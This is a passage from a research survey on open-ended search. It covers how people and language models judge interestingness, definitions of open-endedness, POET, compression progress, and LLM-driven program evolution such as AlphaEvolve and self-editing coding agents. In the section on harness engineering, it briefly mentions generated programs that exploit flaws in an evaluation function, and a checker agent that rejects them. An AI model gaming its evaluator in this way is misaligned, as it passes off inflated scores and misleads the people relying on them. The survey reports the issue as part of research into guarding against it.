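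One test measured how well a simple statistical model could distinguish the 3,205 listed theorems from the rest. The model used features that are available as soon as a theorem is proved, such as the length of the statement and proof, and the chain of earlier results on which the proof depends. A language model also rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same subfield, so guessing scores 0.5. The features scored 0.783, and the language model scored 0.759 when given only the statement. Combining the two raised the score to 0.813.

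This comparison favored the features, because they included information about the proof. When the language model was also given the proof, it tied with the features on main results. It also tied on named theorems and did better on theorems from curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems. Gangloff attributes this lead to the model's knowledge of the results that people teach and regard as landmarks. On ordinary research papers, where many of the features are unavailable, the language model scored 0.669 and features of the statement scored 0.529.

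Gangloff also asked how far three groups agree: the contributors who mark main results, the curators of lists and the community that names theorems. On main results, one set of feature weights shared across the groups scored 0.758, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to the contributors alone. Chance is 0.5, so the shared weights kept 91 percent of the improvement over chance. They kept 99 percent for the lists and 98 percent for the names. The features showed no distinct tastes in subfields such as algebra and probability, but individual authors had small, stable preferences.

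The shared weights favor a long proof of a short statement, especially one that draws on a deep chain of results from several subfields. This is good evidence that mathematicians' selections are partly predictable. It is weaker evidence about interest itself, because contributors may list a result for teaching purposes or out of convention. A measure that captures 91 percent of a group's predictable selections can also miss whatever the features don't describe.

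### Do models and people like the same problems?

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) asked 63 people with college-level mathematics experience and 12 language models to rate how interesting competition problems and variations of them were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, its average ratings explained about 48 to 78 percent of the variation in the human averages. Ratings from one half of the human group explained 72 percent of the variation in the other half's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

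The models matched the spread of human ratings less well. Mishra and colleagues calculated how far, on average, one group's ratings would have to move to reproduce another's. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points, while the distance between GPT-5's ratings and the human ratings was 21.2. Mistral 7B, a small model, was the only single model that came close, at 12.4. A pool of four models reached 9.07, which suggests that several judges can represent varied tastes better than one.

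The models also seemed to judge by different standards from people. The reasoning models' ratings of interest and difficulty were very strongly correlated, with a squared correlation of 0.9 or more, compared with an average of 0.47 within individual people. When the researchers asked contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad to rate the importance of various reasons, the contestants' answers covered the whole scale. Most models gave only one or two different answers per reason, even when asked 50 times.

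The test most relevant to a search used problems that language models had written. People rated many of these as interesting, but the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.336 with theirs, which was not statistically significant. Models that agreed with people on human-written problems were no more likely to agree with them on model-written ones. The study was small and both sets of problems came from competition mathematics, but it is a reason not to assume that a judge tested on familiar examples will work on whatever a search produces.

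### The cost of a built-in judge

A search that selects whatever a judge likes will also select things the judge rates highly by mistake. Hand-made descriptors have loopholes too, such as the foot-contact descriptor that did not count contact by a robot's elbows, but someone can read the descriptor's definition and work out what went wrong. It is much harder to find out why a language model preferred one noisy picture to another, or to notice what it never selects.

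Knowing the canon helps a judge recognize things similar to those people already value, but it can also lead the judge to overlook useful intermediate steps, as rewarding resemblance to a target can. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder included a crescent and a donut, which resembled nothing that visitors later prized. People have blind spots too, but Picbreeder had many visitors, and each could decide on the spot that an egg now looked like a teapot. A single language model with fixed instructions applies one set of preferences to every choice, so its taste is more like a fixed objective, although nobody has written that objective down.

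Gangloff found that two kinds of choice were especially difficult. In one test, a language model wrote dull variants of theorems that mathematicians had singled out. With the trivial variants removed, the language-model judge ranked the original first in 45 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for random guessing. The features seemed to do better, at 62 percent, but only because some of them used the surrounding text, which mathematicians had written with the original in mind.

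The other difficult choice was between new definitions. The judge scored 0.549 and the features available at the start scored 0.609, while a definition's later use scored 0.677. The judges in these tests were open models from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But if the value of a definition depends on what people later build with it, a judge who sees only the definition lacks important information. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use, which means spending time on many that turn out not to be useful.

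## What makes a process open-ended, and who decides?

People and language models can judge whether a single picture, task or theorem is interesting, but judging whether a process is open-ended means deciding whether it will keep producing interesting things. Researchers in artificial life, who build simulations with some of the properties of living things, have worked on this question for decades. They take natural evolution as their example, because it has produced new forms for billions of years without a final target.

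### Artificial worlds that slowed down

In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, the organisms are small programs that copy themselves. They mutate and compete for processor time and memory on a virtual computer. Ray wrote no fitness function, so a program simply survives or dies out. In several runs, some programs evolved into parasites that used other programs' copying code. Their hosts then evolved immunity, and new parasites followed.

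But Tierra and similar systems eventually stopped producing much that was new. PolyWorld simulates creatures in a two-dimensional world. Lehman and Stanley report that these creatures came to flock and forage without being programmed to, but that innovation later appeared to slow there too.

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed activity statistics to test for such slowdowns. Each component of the system, such as a genotype, has a counter that goes up as long as the component persists. A component that persists much longer than it would by chance is presumably useful. To estimate the effect of chance, researchers run a copy of the system in which selection is random. They then classify the original system as having no adaptive activity, a bounded amount, or an amount that keeps growing.

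In 1997, Bedau and others applied these statistics to Evita, a simpler relative of Tierra, and did not find the signs of open-endedness that they saw in nature. Geb, a later system that addressed criticisms of PolyWorld, passed the test, but Lehman and Stanley note that its results did not seem to match the diversity or complexity of natural evolution. Passing the test evidently did not satisfy the people who had wanted one, and many of them concluded that simulated worlds had to be more detailed and lifelike.

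### Adaptation or novelty?

Bedau tests for a continuing supply of adaptive traits, which help their carriers survive or reproduce. In 2003, Russell Standish asked more broadly under what conditions an evolving system will continue to produce new forms. Lehman and Stanley built on this and defined open-endedness as the continual production of novelty. Under their definition, a new form has to be different but need not be useful. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that this departs from the more widely accepted view. They also rely on the controversial position in biology that selection is not the main cause of complexity and can even prevent it by eliminating intermediate forms.

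Lehman and Stanley's definition has the advantage of applying to any task for which someone can define novelty. For example, a checkers program that evolves against a world-class opponent loses all its early games, so a score for winning cannot guide it. They suggest rewarding the program for losing in new ways, and expect that it would eventually run out of new ways to lose and start to win.

In the maze, novelty search can go on finding new end points forever after a robot has reached the goal, because two positions can always differ by a smaller amount. Lehman and Stanley's definition counts this process as open-ended, though they admit that a human observer would find it "underwhelming", since each new robot just drives through the maze and stops somewhere slightly different. They leave the difference between complexity and interesting complexity to future research.

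### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to exclude such cases by including an observer in the definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be pictures, programs, trained agents or anything else. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E stands for its average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

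- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that if the observer stopped learning at any point, a less predictable artifact would always come later. The second means that seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

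Four simple sequences show how the conditions work together:

| Sequence | Loss for artifact 6 after seeing 2 | Loss for artifact 9 after seeing 2 | Loss for artifact 6 after seeing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls of a die that the observer knows is fair | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Random numbers from a range that doubles each time | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Three tunes in rotation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Lessons that build on each other | 4 | 7 | 2 |

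The losses for the two random sequences are in bits. Every roll of the die is equally hard to predict, and seeing more rolls doesn't help, so the die fails both conditions. The T-th number in the second sequence is drawn from 2ᵀ possibilities, which gives a loss of T bits. Later numbers are harder to predict, but past numbers contain no information about them, so this sequence is novel but not learnable.

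The tunes are a finite catalogue. Suppose an unfamiliar tune has a loss of 3 and a familiar one a loss of 0. Hearing the third tune makes it predictable from then on, but no later tune can have a loss above 3. Any finite catalogue fails the novelty condition because a loss that can take only finitely many values cannot keep rising. Only the lessons, with a loss of T − t, meet both conditions.

In 2023, Sigaud and others proposed a definition that also had an observer, but it required only that something new to that observer would always appear later. Hughes and colleagues say their own version is more precise and can rule out white noise on a screen.

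The novelty condition set by Hughes and colleagues is loose, since losses of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on would count as endless novelty even though each surprise is hardly greater than the last. Their learnability condition is strict enough to fail if even one extra observation doesn't help, so they also suggest a weaker version in which extra history only has to be likely to help.

### Observer, loss and time span

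Applying the definition requires choosing an observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn anything from the designs, an engineering student finds them both new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is a more realistic example. It is open-ended for strong players because they find its successive strategies surprising and can learn from them. It would never surprise an observer who already knew the perfect strategy, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn more from it. A superhuman system is therefore open-ended for people only as long as they can still learn from it.

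The second thing the observer chooses is the loss. Hughes and colleagues don't define interestingness separately, because they consider an artifact's interesting features to be the ones the observer chooses to predict. A research student reading another laboratory's papers, for example, tries to predict the methods, not the fonts. The loss determines which differences count, much as the behavior descriptor does in novelty search. Hughes and colleagues require only that the observer choose the loss without knowing the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts and make up a sequence that meets both conditions.

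The third choice is the time span. AdA, an agent that learns from a pool of 25 billion task variants in a simulated world, keeps gaining new abilities for about a month of training before novelty starts to level off, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended over that period. That label requires a somewhat relaxed reading of the novelty condition, because the last artifact before any deadline has no successor to exceed it. A person's memory also limits the time span. Someone reading ever more complex encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the earlier ones, and more reading then no longer makes the next article easier to predict.

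From this definition, Hughes and colleagues also conclude that the foundation models of the time, such as large language models, were not open-ended for an observer able to model their training data. A fixed dataset that a model can learn must eventually stop surprising such an observer. This argument covers only models trained on fixed data, and the researchers acknowledge that retraining a model on new data, or giving it new information in its context, complicates their conclusion.

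Hughes and colleagues also reply to the objection that a definition that depends on an observer must be subjective. Once the observer and the loss are fixed, researchers can measure open-endedness objectively, for instance by testing how well people predict a system's next artifacts. The choice of observer is still not objective. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want artifacts that are valuable to people and systems that people can oversee.

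### How POET invents its own tasks

Novelty search looks for new behavior in a fixed environment, which limits what it can find. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the environments evolve too. Their agents are simulated two-legged walkers controlled by neural networks, and their environments are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The program starts with a flat course and an untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

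1. At intervals, it mutates courses whose walkers are doing well, for example by making the gaps wider. A new course has to meet a minimal criterion: the walker it inherits must score at least 50, so that the course is not too hard, and at most 300, so that it is not too easy. The program gives priority to the most novel courses and retires the oldest when there are too many.
2. It trains each walker on its own course. It tries many slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the weights toward the copies that did well.
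3. At intervals, it tests walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The third step can help in unexpected ways. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to move in a crouch. The program copied it to a new course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and it learned to stand up and jump. The program then copied this walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one and eventually scored 349. With the same amount of training, the crouching walker reached only 309.

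Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could solve the courses that POET had invented and solved. A course counted as solved if the walker reached the end with a score of at least 230. On five such courses, walkers trained from scratch never scored above 40 in five attempts per course. Many stopped in front of an obstacle, since standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

Another test used a curriculum that started with flat ground and gradually increased the obstacles until they matched a target course. It was given as much training as POET had used on the sequence of courses leading to that target. The curriculum often succeeded with the easiest group of targets but failed with the two harder groups.

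These comparisons favor POET in the same way that the comparison with Picbreeder favored human visitors. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, and the training budget did not count the branches that led elsewhere. Wang and colleagues say that POET cannot guarantee reaching a goal chosen in advance. A fairer test compared three ordinary runs of POET with three in which walkers could not move between courses. Without transfers, POET never solved a course in the hardest category, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. This is good evidence that transfers matter, at least on obstacle courses.

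### Judging a course by how it ranks walkers

The original POET compared courses by features its designers had picked, such as stump height and gap width. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) instead compared courses by how well different walkers do on each one. They reason that a course is new in a useful way if it changes which walkers do best. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground but may be best at stepping over high stumps.

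To describe a course, the program tests all current and archived walkers on it. It clips very low and very high scores, because they show only that a walker failed completely or mastered the course. It then replaces the scores with ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The novelty of a course is its average distance to the five courses with the most similar ranks.

Suppose three walkers have ranks of (0.5, 0, −0.5) on flat ground. If a slightly rougher course puts them in the same order, its distance from the flat course is 0, however different it looks. If a course with stumps reverses the order, its ranks are (−0.5, 0, 0.5), and its distance from the flat course is √(1 + 0 + 1), or about 1.41.

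With the original obstacles, this measure produced courses as varied and difficult as the hand-picked features did, but needed about 82 percent more computation. However, it also works for terrain that has no obvious list of features, so Wang and colleagues could generate landscapes with CPPNs, the small networks that draw Picbreeder's pictures. Here, the networks return the height of the ground at each point.

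The measure removes the list of terrain features, and Wang and colleagues call it completely independent of the domain, but it still ranks walkers by a score that people designed. That score rewards walkers for moving forward while keeping their bodies level and using little force. With a different score, such as one for jumping high, the same courses could rank the walkers differently, and other courses would count as new. The measure also depends on which walkers exist, so it misses differences between courses that would matter only to walkers that have not yet evolved. Choosing the reward has therefore replaced choosing a descriptor, and an objective now helps determine what counts as different.

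Wang and colleagues also needed a way to measure progress without a goal. Their measure, ANNECS (accumulated number of novel environments created and solved), counts the courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far and that the system later solves. In the original POET, ANNECS leveled off after about 20,000 iterations, as the program ran out of new combinations of obstacles. In Enhanced POET, it rose somewhat more slowly after 30,000 iterations but was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000.

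*Enhanced POET* also repeats the comparison with ordinary training, using 15 courses from five runs. Training from scratch and training on a gradual curriculum could both solve courses from early in the runs, but did significantly worse than POET on later ones. Training from scratch solved none of the courses from the last tenth of the runs.

*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) treats a rising ANNECS as a sign that an algorithm continually produces novel and interesting environments. ANNECS doesn't support so strong a claim, because a completely new kind of terrain and another rough hill each add one to the count, as long as the hill is difficult enough. The count also can't show that a process will never stop. Wang and colleagues expect Enhanced POET to run out of passable terrain eventually, which they attribute to the limits of obstacle courses rather than to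 the algorithm.

### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a measure of interestingness that needs no human judge. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, explain that something is interesting if it helps a learner compress all its data further. The length of the compressed data has two parts:

total length = length of the model + length of the data when described with the model.

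Suppose a learner has 1,000 bits of observations and no model. It then discovers a pattern that takes 100 bits to describe and lets it encode the observations in another 500 bits. The total falls from 1,000 to 600 bits, so the compression progress is 400 bits. Pure noise gives no progress because it contains no pattern, and a pattern the learner already knows gives no progress either.

Compression progress solves a problem with simpler measures. A learner that seeks out whatever it predicts badly can get stuck on noise, as TAXONS can with a flickering camera. Measures of rarity require someone to decide which things count as the same. Compression progress also depends on the learner, but it doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

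Hughes and colleagues give a version of their definition that also uses compression. Artifacts must take more and more bits to describe for an observer who has stopped learning, but fewer bits for one who has seen more of the history. They suspect this version is equivalent to their main definition under suitable conditions.

A learner knows its compression progress only after doing the work, but a search has to decide beforehand where to spend its effort. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore redefine interestingness as the compression progress a learner can expect in the future, and ask whether past progress helps predict it. They use Kʳ(x), the length of the shortest program that produces the data x within r steps. As r increases, Kʳ(x) sometimes drops, and each drop is a breakthrough. For example, a program limited to few steps may have to store the digits of pi, while a much shorter program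 can calculate them if it is allowed more steps.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the probability of another drop falls exponentially with the time since the last one. The expected amount of progress also depends on which data are assumed to be likely. Experiments with three very simple kinds of computer were consistent with the theory. The result supports favoring questions that have recently led to discoveries. But it describes averages over a huge range of possible data, so it cannot rule out a late breakthrough on a particular problem.

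The paper also argues against relying on a language model's taste, which OMNI uses to pick tasks for a learning agent. Language models learned from human writing, so they mostly predict what a person would find worth learning. An artificial learner has different knowledge and learns differently, so other things may help it progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that a language model has no special insight into what it could itself still learn to compress. They conclude that its taste may not be universal, especially in areas people have not explored.

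This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits Mishra and colleagues' finding that models' ratings of model-written mathematics problems did not reliably match people's. How much it matters depends on what the search is for. If the aim is to find things people will value, a judge with human taste is an advantage. A learner guided by compression progress could just as well spend years studying the patterns of ripples in a pond. Even then, people choose what data the learner receives and what kinds of model it can use.

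### Building from reusable parts

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what a system can build. The system has a minimal set P of primitives, which are basic operations or representations such as comparing two things or retrieving the most similar example. A set C of operators combines these, for instance by sequencing them, repeating them or choosing between them. The closure, L(P, C), is everything the system can build this way. A system is open-ended if it can search this closure and generate an unbounded range of solutions across different worlds.

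On this view, something is interesting if it expands the closure. Suppose a robot has the primitives "step forward" and "turn left", and can only perform them in a fixed order. It can follow any fixed route, but not the rule "turn left if there is a wall ahead". A way to detect walls and an operator for choosing between actions would make this rule and many others possible.

The requirement to solve problems in different worlds is essential. The command "step forward" and the operator "do this, then that" are enough to produce infinitely many programs, but all of them walk in a straight line and differ only in distance. Someone therefore has to decide which worlds to include and what counts as solving a problem in them.

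Momennejad and Raileanu criticize POET for reusing skills only as wholes. Once a walker has learned to jump, POET can move it to another course, but it doesn't separate jumping into parts that could be useful for a different kind of task. They make a similar criticism of novelty search, which collects different outcomes without learning how to combine their components. To encourage a system to learn this, they propose training it to predict the next primitive in a solution.

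### Where do the definitions disagree?

The table applies four of these ideas to the same processes. For POET, the second row gives Hughes and colleagues' verdict, and the fourth gives the shortcoming that Momennejad and Raileanu point out, although they still list POET among open-ended systems.

| Idea | New end points in a solved maze | Random numbers from a growing range | POET |
|---|---|---|---|
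| Continual novelty | Open-ended | Open-ended, if the descriptor records the numbers | Open-ended while new courses keep appearing |
| Novelty and learnability | Not open-ended for someone who knows the maze | Not open-ended, because past numbers don't help | Open-ended until it reaches a plateau |
| Compression progress | Little progress once the learner has a map | No progress once the learner knows the rule for the range | Progress while new courses reveal new patterns |
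| Reusable parts | New outcomes, but no new parts to reuse | No parts to reuse | Reuses whole skills, without separating them into parts |

Hughes and colleagues consider whether POET's courses and walkers continue to surprise and teach a human observer, while Momennejad and Raileanu consider whether its walkers acquire parts they could use in an unfamiliar world. More experiments with POET would not settle which standard to judge it by, since someone who needs a varied supply of training tasks has reason to prefer the first, and someone who wants an agent that can handle a completely different kind of task has reason to prefer the second.

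## What does diversity add when language models write the candidates?

In most of the searches described so far, new candidates came from random changes, such as a flipped bit or noise added to a network's weights. Random changes to a computer program usually break it, but a language model trained on code can propose changes that make sense. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes these changes as syntactically aware edits that follow the logic of the parent programs and a human user's advice.

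But training also biases a model toward certain outputs. When language models replaced Picbreeder's visitors, they kept publishing variations of the same fox or fishbone, and a model that writes programs can similarly keep returning to one approach. Many systems therefore combine a language model with an archive or another way of maintaining diversity, and several studies from 2026 test whether this helps.

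### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known of these systems is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe as follows:

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.
2. The system takes a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs that serve as inspiration.
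3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt that asks a language model for an improvement.
4. The model replies with new code for some of the marked parts.
5. The system runs the changed program, scores it, adds it to the database if it is promising, and returns to step 2.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an answer, rather than evolving the answer itself. Each program had a fixed amount of time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far.

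AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had held the record for 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of the computing resources in Google's data centers.

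AlphaEvolve has a fixed objective, which is to raise the user's scores. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers to specify the evaluation metrics. Diversity serves only to improve those scores. Novikov and colleagues report that adding metrics often improves the result on the one the user cares about. They suggest that programs that excel on different metrics have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples.

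### Who chooses the axes?

AlphaEvolve's database draws on MAP-Elites and on island models, in which several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the designers published no further details, so outsiders don't know which descriptor it uses, if any. OpenEvolve, an open-source version, gives each island its own grid, with axes such as complexity and diversity.

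Later systems make similar choices. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves programs for ranking search results, uses code length and edit distance as its dimensions. Edit distance is the number of character changes needed to turn one program into another. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) uses the same two dimensions and adds performance as a third. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity. In OpenEvolve and RankEvolve, a new program replaces the elite in an occupied cell only if it scores higher.

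The people who build these systems therefore choose both the axes and the score. Their axes are easy to apply to almost any task because they measure a program's text instead of what it does. Novelty search and MAP-Elites usually avoid this kind of comparison. Two programs can differ in length and share hardly any lines, yet produce the same arrangement of circles. A grid based on text would keep both, but it might make two short programs with very different ideas compete for one cell.

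Some systems rely more on islands. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes islands as a way for AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve to avoid settling too early on one approach. The paper's own system, Vesper, lets coding agents edit whole programs and uses a second agent to reject programs that exploit flaws in the evaluation function.

### An archive of agents that edit themselves

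In AlphaEvolve, the language model improves other programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to coding agents that edit their own code. Each agent is a language model plus the software that gives it tools and a way of working. The agents change only this software, not the model.

The archive starts with one simple agent. In each round, the program picks a parent from the archive. The parent studies the records of its own benchmark test, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of itself. The program tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. This is a minimal criterion, since even a low-scoring agent can meet it.

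An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The archive has no behavior descriptor, so its variety comes from keeping old agents and favoring those with few children.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. Part of the gain on the 50 tasks was therefore specific to them or due to luck, but most of it also appeared on the full benchmark.

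The new software also improved the results of other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the search, the first agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came from better tools and procedures, such as replacing exact lines in a file and choosing the best of several attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search without the archive, and it did worse on both benchmarks. However, this version always edited the most recent agent that could still edit code, even if an earlier one was better. A bad change therefore harmed everything that followed. The comparison shows that keeping old agents helps, but not that an archive is better than keeping only the best one.

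The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent is more suggestive, because it included two agents that scored lower than their parents and that a strict hillclimber would have discarded. But this was one run, and the scores were noisy, so the two agents may not have been worse than their parents. The search also optimized for a benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve too, which would make the search less dependent on a single objective.

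### Programs that fight for memory

Core War makes it easier to see what a descriptor does. In this game, programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory, and each tries to make the others crash. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. Its version of MAP-Elites sorted the warriors by how many parallel threads they started and how much memory they used.

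At each moment of a battle, the surviving warriors split a fixed amount of fitness equally. If two warriors fight and both survive, each ends with 1 point. If one eliminates the other halfway through, the winner ends with 1.5 points and the loser with 0.5.

In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7 percent of the human warriors on average. A set of eight attempts beat 22.1 percent of them and the evolved set beat 89.1 percent, counting a human warrior as beaten if any member of the set beat it. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of evolution, because each of the 294 searches ran for 1,000 iterations, far more than eight attempts. The evolved warriors were also specialists, each beating or tying with only 27.9 percent of the human warriors on average.

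A second experiment evolved a series of warriors, each against the earlier winners. The scoring rule stayed the same, but the opponents changed, so a warrior could score differently in a later round. The warriors became better at beating human-written opponents that had not been used to evolve them. Their results against these opponents also became more alike across separate runs, although their code did not. A changing objective can thus reduce variety in behavior, even when each round uses MAP-Elites.

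Kumar and colleagues then replaced the grid with a single cell, so that the search kept only the best warrior. This version did significantly worse, especially in later rounds, which is some of the clearest evidence that diversity can help a language model raise a score. The task may be unusually favorable to diversity, though, because a small change to a warrior can completely change the outcome of a battle, making it risky to build only on the current best.

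### Does it help to mix language models?

*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) extended this system to four language models: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model ran its own search and sent its best warrior to the others after every round. One axis of the descriptor was code length multiplied by average lifespan, and the other was the share of memory that a warrior touched.

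The first axis gives the same value to quite different warriors, such as one with 10 instructions that lasts 8,000 steps and one with 80 instructions that lasts 1,000. Lifespan also affects fitness, so this axis is not independent of the score. Donaghy and Rastogi say they kept the original study's axes, but Kumar and colleagues describe using the number of threads instead of this product.

The comparison used nearly the same number of model calls in each condition, about 250 per round:

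| Who wrote the warriors | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches with the same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches with different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Running four searches with the same model did not increase coverage, but mixing models did. Of the warriors that a search received from different models, 42 to 48 percent filled an empty cell, compared with 9 to 35 percent when all four searches used the same model. This fits the idea that each model tends to produce different kinds of warriors and so leaves different cells empty.

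The evidence on quality is weaker. A caption in the paper gives the highest final QD-score to the searches with the same model, which contradicts the table. Battles with more warriors also have more fitness available, so searches that collect more opponents may have inflated QD-scores.

A test against human-written warriors avoids this problem. The best warriors from the mixed group beat or tied with more of these opponents than warriors from the same model alone or with copies of itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model, they beat or tied with 85 percent in the mixed group and 82.5 percent with copies, a difference well within the variation between runs. Haiku's rate rose from 53.8 to 70 percent. The best model alone might therefore do almost as well for someone who wants only one strong warrior, but there is good reason to mix models when the goal is to find many kinds.

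### What happens without the diversity?

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without several of its parts. Performance fell when they gave the model the same initial program every time or when they used only a small model, which shows the value of building on earlier programs and of using a strong model. They did not report a test that kept evolution and removed only the diversity mechanism, so the results don't show whether MAP-Elites or islands helped.

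*CodeEvolve* (2025) tests the value of diversity more directly, by replacing the MAP-Elites grid with a population that admits a program only if it beats the worst current member. The paper concludes that MAP-Elites was necessary to surpass AlphaEvolve's results, and that a version with Voronoi cells worked best.

In the largest comparison, however, keeping a larger archive of top programs did not significantly improve the best results for any combination of model and problem. The baseline always edited the best program found so far. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 search methods on three mathematical problems with four language models, using more than 3.1 million model outputs.

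They also estimated how likely each method was to beat the baseline on at least 7 of the 12 combinations. The highest estimate, 91.4 percent, was for a method that usually edited the best program but picked a random earlier one 20 percent of the time. The full OpenEvolve method, with its grid and islands, had the lowest, 3.3 percent. After correction for the number of comparisons, no method was significantly better than the baseline. Each alternative had only five runs per combination, so the tests could have missed a small benefit.

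*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) also reports strong results from a simple method, one that keeps no archive. The method samples up to 512 edits of the best program from a language model, runs them all, and keeps the best edit if it is at least as good as its parent. In under five hours, it found the best published packing of 26 circles in a square, with radii adding up to 2.635983, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863.

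On another problem, Beck and colleagues tried adding separate populations, random earlier programs, or programs chosen for being unlike the others, but none gave a significant advantage. Randomly changing the language model's weights was also a worse source of variety than ordinary sampling, in which the model picks at random among likely next words. This suggests that a model's normal output can already be varied enough for some tasks.

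### Samples, models and the problem itself

Drawing more samples explains part of these systems' success. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave each method $20 of model use on nine mathematical problems. Independent attempts without evolution matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate evolutionary system, on four of them. A second simple method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, matched or beat it on six. Requiring only that programs run without errors is somewhat like a minimal criterion, although the method does not reward novelty.

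The language model often matters more than the search method. On circle packing, Gupta and colleagues' baseline scored an average of 78.4 percent with a 3-billion-parameter model and 98.6 percent with a 20-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model had only a fifth as many attempts. The best division of the budget among different search methods raised the smaller model's score only to 79.2 percent.

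How people state the problem can matter even more. On one inequality, all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, as AlphaEvolve had before them. After the researchers reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method they tried reached 0.3482. Gideoni and colleagues describe current systems as open-ended only in a confined sense, because people still fix the most important parts of the search.

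The table puts the comparisons together:

| Study | What changed | Effect | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novikov and colleagues | Same starting program every time | Worse | Building on earlier results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Only the latest working agent kept | Worse | Keeping old agents |
| *CodeEvolve* | Grid replaced by the fittest programs | Worse | Diversity |
| Kumar and colleagues | Grid reduced to one cell | Worse | Diversity |
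| Gupta and colleagues | Full OpenEvolve instead of editing the best program | Usually no better, often worse | Diversity and other additions together |
| Beck and colleagues | Diversity mechanisms added | No significant gain | Diversity |
| Gideoni and colleagues | Evolution replaced by independent attempts | As good or better on 4 of 9 problems | More samples |
| Donaghy and Rastogi | Four models instead of one | More coverage, less certain gain in quality | Differences between models |

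These studies differ in tasks, models and what they removed, so they don't give a single percentage for how much of the gain comes from diversity. For mathematical problems with a precise score, the best-supported default is to repeatedly edit the best program and add an archive only if tests show it helps. Core War is an exception, possibly because its grid measured what the warriors did, while OpenEvolve's typical axes describe the text of the programs. Testing this would require running the same system with both kinds of descriptor.

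### Do the new proofs refute the case against objectives?

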